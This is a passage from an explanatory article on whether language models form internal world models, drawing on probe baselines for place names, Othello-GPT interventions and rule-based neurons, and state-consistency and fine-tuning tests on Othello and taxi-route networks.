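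Garg supplied one in October 2026, along with a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap between them that a probe recovers is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg computed the floor for place names from counts of two- to four-character sequences. These counts alone reached an R² of 0.61 for world places, since spelling is a good clue to language and some strings in the data, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", include the location. With the ceiling set at 1, the largest Llama-2 model recovers (0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77%, of the gap between floor and ceiling. The figure is 75% for US places, 86% for songs, films and books, 58% for historical figures and 54% for headlines.

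On the New York City list, by contrast, the 70-billion-weight model's score of 0.359 is indistinguishable from the spelling floor of 0.33 (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The smallest model's score of 0.219 is below the floor. The largest model's lead on this list may only reflect better use of borough names and street numbers, though Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that it pointed towards detailed maps of individual cities in future models.

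Garg ran the same calculation on Othello-GPT, computing the floor from the move list without flipping any discs. The linear probe for black, white and empty squares got 74% right against a floor of 80%, a score of −0.30. The linear probe for mine, theirs and empty, the encoding Nanda found, got 99% right against a floor of 81%, a score of 0.92, meaning it recovered 92% of the gap.

The 77% and 92% figures measure different things. In Othello, any score above the floor depends on working out which discs have flipped. A place's coordinates are fixed, so a model can beat the spelling floor simply by remembering that Lyon is in France.

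Barenholtz therefore used a baseline that includes some of this knowledge. Static word vectors, an older technology, give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. The average vector of the words in a name predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, no better than Garg's letter patterns, and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Some of the signal comes from associations with individual words. Places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while places further west have vectors closer to those of the names of American universities.

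Averaged word vectors do not distinguish one Springfield from another, so Barenholtz also tried vectors that belong to particular Wikipedia articles. On the places and people that have such vectors, they scored 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, compared with about 0.9 and 0.82 for Llama-2-7b. Llama-2's median error for places was much smaller, at 758 km compared with 2,448 km. The comparison also favours the article vectors, because they already identify the right Springfield and were trained on the source of the test data. Still, most of the probe's score can be reached without a network that processes the name.

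Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why. Let Pᵢ be how often word i appears and Pᵢⱼ how often words i and j appear close together. They assume that

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(dᵢⱼ),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two things in space or time, and C is some function of that distance. In other words, how much more often than chance two names occur together depends only on how far apart their referents are. For evenly spaced items, Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors trained on such text vary as sine and cosine waves of position. The longest waves change gradually from one end of the range to the other, so a weighted sum of a few of them gives a rough coordinate, and shorter waves sharpen it. They find the predicted shapes in large language models too. Years form a curved line and months form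 a closed circle, so a model's activations can represent something that wraps round, whatever Llama-2 does with longitude.

Word vectors still place the months in a circle after the researchers delete every sentence that mentions two months together, because many other words also vary with the season. As with colour words, the statistics of text reflect some of the real layout of places, because people tend to mention nearby places together. A model that compresses those statistics will reproduce that layout whether or not it ever uses it to work out a distance.

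Tests of newer models mostly look at answers instead of activations. *GPSBench* (2026) gave coordinates to 14 models and asked what was there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 96.5% of the time and the right city 23.0% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 81.1% and 12.9%. Adding small random errors to the coordinates made little difference, which suggests that the models had not just memorised strings of digits. They were still far more accurate about countries than cities, as Llama-2 was. Part of the difficulty may be that digits in a prompt do not show which places are close together. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model a continuous encoding of location as well, and finds signs that its activations become more spatially organised.

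## Tests of how the models use what they represent, 2023 to 2026

Editing Othello-GPT's internal board changes the moves it predicts, so the network uses the board at least some of the time, though it may not always need to. For each position in a game, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which their linear probes got all 64 squares right. They also applied the network's last step, which turns a vector into move probabilities, to the vector at every layer, and found the earliest layer at which the N likeliest moves were exactly the N legal ones. If the network works out its moves from the board, the complete board should appear at an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves often appear first, and this becomes more common as the game goes on.

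A legal move depends on only a few squares, so the network might compute those squares before the rest of the board. Nanda and colleagues checked this with looser standards, such as counting only the squares that make each legal move legal, but the moves still often came first. They suggest that shortcuts become good enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and each empty one is more likely to be a legal move. Yet when they edited the network's representation of the board in 1,000 positions after move 30, the predictions still changed to match, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. The network may run a shortcut alongside the board computation, or it may make a rough prediction early and correct it from the board in later layers.

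### Many local rules

In mid-2024, student researchers in Nanda's training programme studied how Othello-GPT computes the board. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) describes one rule they found in a single neuron: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The students conjectured that the network works out colours by adding up many such rules rather than by using "a crisp algorithm with a short description length". People now call this the "bag of heuristics" view.

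The rule is sensible but unreliable. Suppose the player who moved to A4 already had a disc on D4, and the opponent held B4 and C4. The move flips B4 and C4, so A4, B4 and C4 now all belong to the player who just moved, who is "them" to the player about to move. But the neuron detects only whether B4 and C4 are occupied. If the move to A4 was legal only because of discs in column A, B4 and C4 did not flip, and the rule may mark them wrongly.

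Rules like this can still produce an accurate board because their outputs add up. Each rule shifts the residual stream slightly along the direction for some square, and later layers use the sum. If several rules apply to the same square and most are right, they outweigh one that is wrong. Later layers can also correct errors from earlier ones.

The number of rules needed is also plausible. There are 960 patterns that can make a move legal, one for each possible combination of playable square, direction and length of trapped line, and each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons of this kind. A transformer cannot apply one rule to each square in turn, as a program would, so it needs something like a separate copy of the rule for each square. Even a simple algorithm might therefore look like a long list of local rules once a transformer has learned it.

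In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the contents of squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

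Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons whose trees matched one particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, this cut the move's probability to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that diagonal made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different line did. The model evidently uses the rules the trees describe, since this drop is about ten times as common where the trees predict it. But in most positions the move's probability stayed above that 1% threshold, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. They also point to circuits that carry flips from one move to the next, which their method cannot capture.

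Their trees take the true board as input. A network can apply a rule such as "this square is empty, the next is theirs and the one after is mine" only if it represents at least that part of the board. So the network could choose moves using both a bag of heuristics and an internal board. How it computes the board remains in dispute.

### Whether the same position gets the same treatment

A patchwork of rules might treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests for this that use only a network's output. The tests treat the world as a finite set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. Two sequences that lead to the same state have exactly the same legal continuations, while two that lead to different states differ in at least one.

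That continuation can be long, so a high rate of legal next moves is weak evidence that a model represents the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each. A program that picks columns at random has no representation of the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of states.

The same-state test takes two sequences that reach the same state. The network generates 30 continuations of the first, using only tokens to which it gives a probability above 1%. If any of those tokens gets 1% or less when the continuation follows the second sequence, the pair scores zero. The different-state test uses the shortest continuations that are legal after one sequence but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the network also treats as legal after only that sequence, and precision is the share of continuations the network treats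 as legal after only one sequence for which this is correct.

They applied the tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks and to new networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consists of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions through a map of 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random variation to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. A perfect score is 1:

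| Training data | Same state | Different states, precision | Different states, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, varied shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi networks chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and linear probes read the current intersection from their activations with 91 to 99% accuracy. These results meet the earlier Othello work's standards for having a map. But the street plan that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Random mistakes alone don't explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate gave a much more accurate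 plan. The networks also performed badly when the researchers forced them to take detours, though the random-walk network did better than the others.

The same-state test is severe. The random-walk network scored 100% when the continuations were one turn long, but only 50% when they were full-length. So its predictions for two routes to the same state usually agree about which turns are possible next, and the disagreements appear further along the route.

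The synthetic version of Othello-GPT passes almost perfectly, while the championship version fails, partly because of the 1% threshold. Strong players never choose some legal moves, so a network that imitates them is likely to give those moves almost no probability. A detour test avoids this problem by counting only illegal moves. When Vafa and colleagues replaced about a tenth of each network's moves with other legal ones, the synthetic version still completed a legal game 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the championship version. Li and colleagues had already reported that the championship version made far more illegal predictions and represented the board less accurately, so Vafa and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they say that the two networks did equally well on earlier tests.

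In both domains, the networks trained on random sequences did best. Shortest routes and expert games visit a narrow set of states, and a network can predict them well using rules that fail in other states. Ordinary text is not random either, so language models may have the same weakness as the taxi networks. Vafa and colleagues tested some language models directly with seating puzzles. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it judged further statements consistently in only 21% of cases.

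### What carries over to a new task

A network could pass all these tests and still be unable to use its representation of the board for anything except predicting moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a trained network is fine-tuned, which means continuing its training on a new task.

They gave each Othello board a label of 0 or 1 at random, so two sequences leading to the same board always shared a label. They fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples, recorded its predictions for other sequences, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. The sequences came from ten-move openings that all used the same squares in different orders, so a list of occupied squares was not enough to tell the boards apart.

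Because the labels are random, an unseen board has no correct answer. What matters is which sequences the network groups together. Write m(x) for the fine-tuned network's prediction on sequence x, and φ(x) for the board that x leads to. The two measures are

same state, same prediction: P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

different state, different prediction: 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

The researchers rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are needed because a network that always predicts 1 scores perfectly on the same-state measure without learning anything.

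A new 12-layer transformer, trained on Othello for this test, gave a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.703 on treating identical boards alike and 0.624 on telling different boards apart. A transformer of the same design that started from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843. So learning Othello first didn't help the network treat identical boards alike, and it made the network more likely to confuse different ones.

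The networks confused different boards more often when the boards allowed the same next moves. The different-state score was 0.458 for these pairs and 0.625 for pairs that allow different next moves. All five kinds of network tested showed this gap. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, its wrong boards often had the right set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks generalise by the set of legal next moves more than by the board itself.

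They report a similar failure in physics. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. After they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, the formula that best fit its answers made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

These results are compatible with a board that researchers can read and edit. A linear probe trained on many thousands of games will find the board if any directions encode it, even if other information is more prominent. Edits show that the layers that predict moves use those directions. Fine-tuning on 100 examples instead shows which information the model first learns to use for a new task. In a network built to predict legal moves, that is likely to be the set of legal moves, especially near the output.

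The paper's transfer results support this reading. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to predict three simple facts about the board, and learning Othello first did help the transformer with these. Its accuracy rose from 75.4% to 95.6% on which colour had more discs, from 85.5% to 96.5% on whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on a similar question about the edges. The transformer had learned something about the board that helped with new tasks, but it did not organise everything it learned around the board.

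### Several sets of rules, and broken rules

Chawla and colleagues found that networks trained on two games represent the board in the same form for both, as the exchange of probe vectors had suggested. If Othello-GPT's rules are all specific to one game, such networks might instead be expected to build a separate set for each. The researchers also traced what happens when the games' rules conflict. In one of their variants, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Many lists of moves are legal in both this variant and standard Othello but lead to different boards, so the network cannot determine from the moves which board is correct.

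It handles this with a small addition to the shared board. Part of layer 4 writes a signal on the squares where the two games disagree, and a single attention head in layer 5 passes it on. Chawla and colleagues pushed this circuit in each direction and measured the effect on moves that are legal in only one of the games. Pushing it one way raised standard Othello's share of the probability on those moves from 48% to 68%, and pushing it the other way lowered the share to 1%. Pushing a different head in the same layer had no effect.

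The network behaves differently when the second game removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. A random game under those rules soon stops looking like standard Othello, so the training data contain almost no ambiguous lists beyond about 12 moves. The network treats longer ambiguous lists as standard Othello. Probes read the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the other game's board with only 67%.

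This is hard to explain if the networks learned a completely separate bag of rules for each game. But these networks had trained on both games, so the experiment does not show that a network trained on one set of rules could adopt another.

Cao and colleagues asked in November 2026 whether the original Othello-GPT also represents the rules. They had it generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own probabilities, and 885 were legal throughout, which works out to about one illegal move in 500. They then inserted illegal moves into real games and trained linear probes on the activations that followed. The probes distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They also sorted moves into four classes (legal, on an occupied square, trapping no discs, or legal only for the other player) with 78% accuracy.

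The probes were worst at recognising moves to occupied squares. That is odd if the network checks the rules, because these violations are the easiest to spot. Outside the centre, a move to an occupied square repeats a square already in the list. The training games contained no illegal moves, so nothing rewarded the network for flagging them. Illegal moves may just produce unusual activations. Cao and colleagues leave to future work whether changing these activations changes what the network does.

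### Disagreements about facts and about words

Mitchell, an AI researcher, was unimpressed by the 2022 Othello paper because a nonlinear probe might have worked out the board by itself. The linear probe result changed her mind about that, especially after she and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed. She accepts that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is causal and relevant to its task, but doubts that it is abstract or efficient to use. In February 2025 she concluded that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models.

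Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, takes nearly the opposite view in *Does AI Understand the World?*, a letter about the original experiment. He calls Othello-GPT "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" and has "little doubt" that models trained on human text do too. He considers whether they really understand to be a philosophical question, because there is no agreed test for understanding.

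Much of this disagreement is about what "world model" means. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, borrows a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table holds fixed answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. A simulator can show what would happen if the sun were heavier. Mitchell puts results about place names at the level of maps. Othello-GPT's representation of the board seems closer to an orrery, since it changes correctly with every move.

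Chawla and colleagues define a world model as any internal representation from which one can reconstruct the current state, and Othello-GPT clearly has one by that definition. Mitchell also requires a world model to adapt to new situations, such as Othello on a 10-by-10 board. Othello-GPT would fail that test, but the test is unfair because the network has no tokens for the extra squares. Fine-tuning is a fairer test of adaptation, and the results are mixed.

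Other disagreements are factual, and experiments could settle them. One is whether Othello-GPT computes its board only from local rules or also has a more general method. Neither the students nor Singh and colleagues could rule out a general method. Another is whether models trained on ordinary text track what they read about as closely as Othello-GPT tracks its board. Ng's confidence on this point is based on extrapolating from a small network that only had to track a 64-square board. Bender's position doesn't depend on either answer, since she denies that form alone can supply meaning, however well a network organises it.

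Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the community behind the proof checker Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This makes it hard to maintain the forecast, made by some sceptics in 2023, that such systems could not reason reliably about novel questions. But we cannot tell from a correct proof whether the model that found it relied on a compact internal model or on an enormous number of local rules, just as we cannot tell from a legal move which of these Othello-GPT used.
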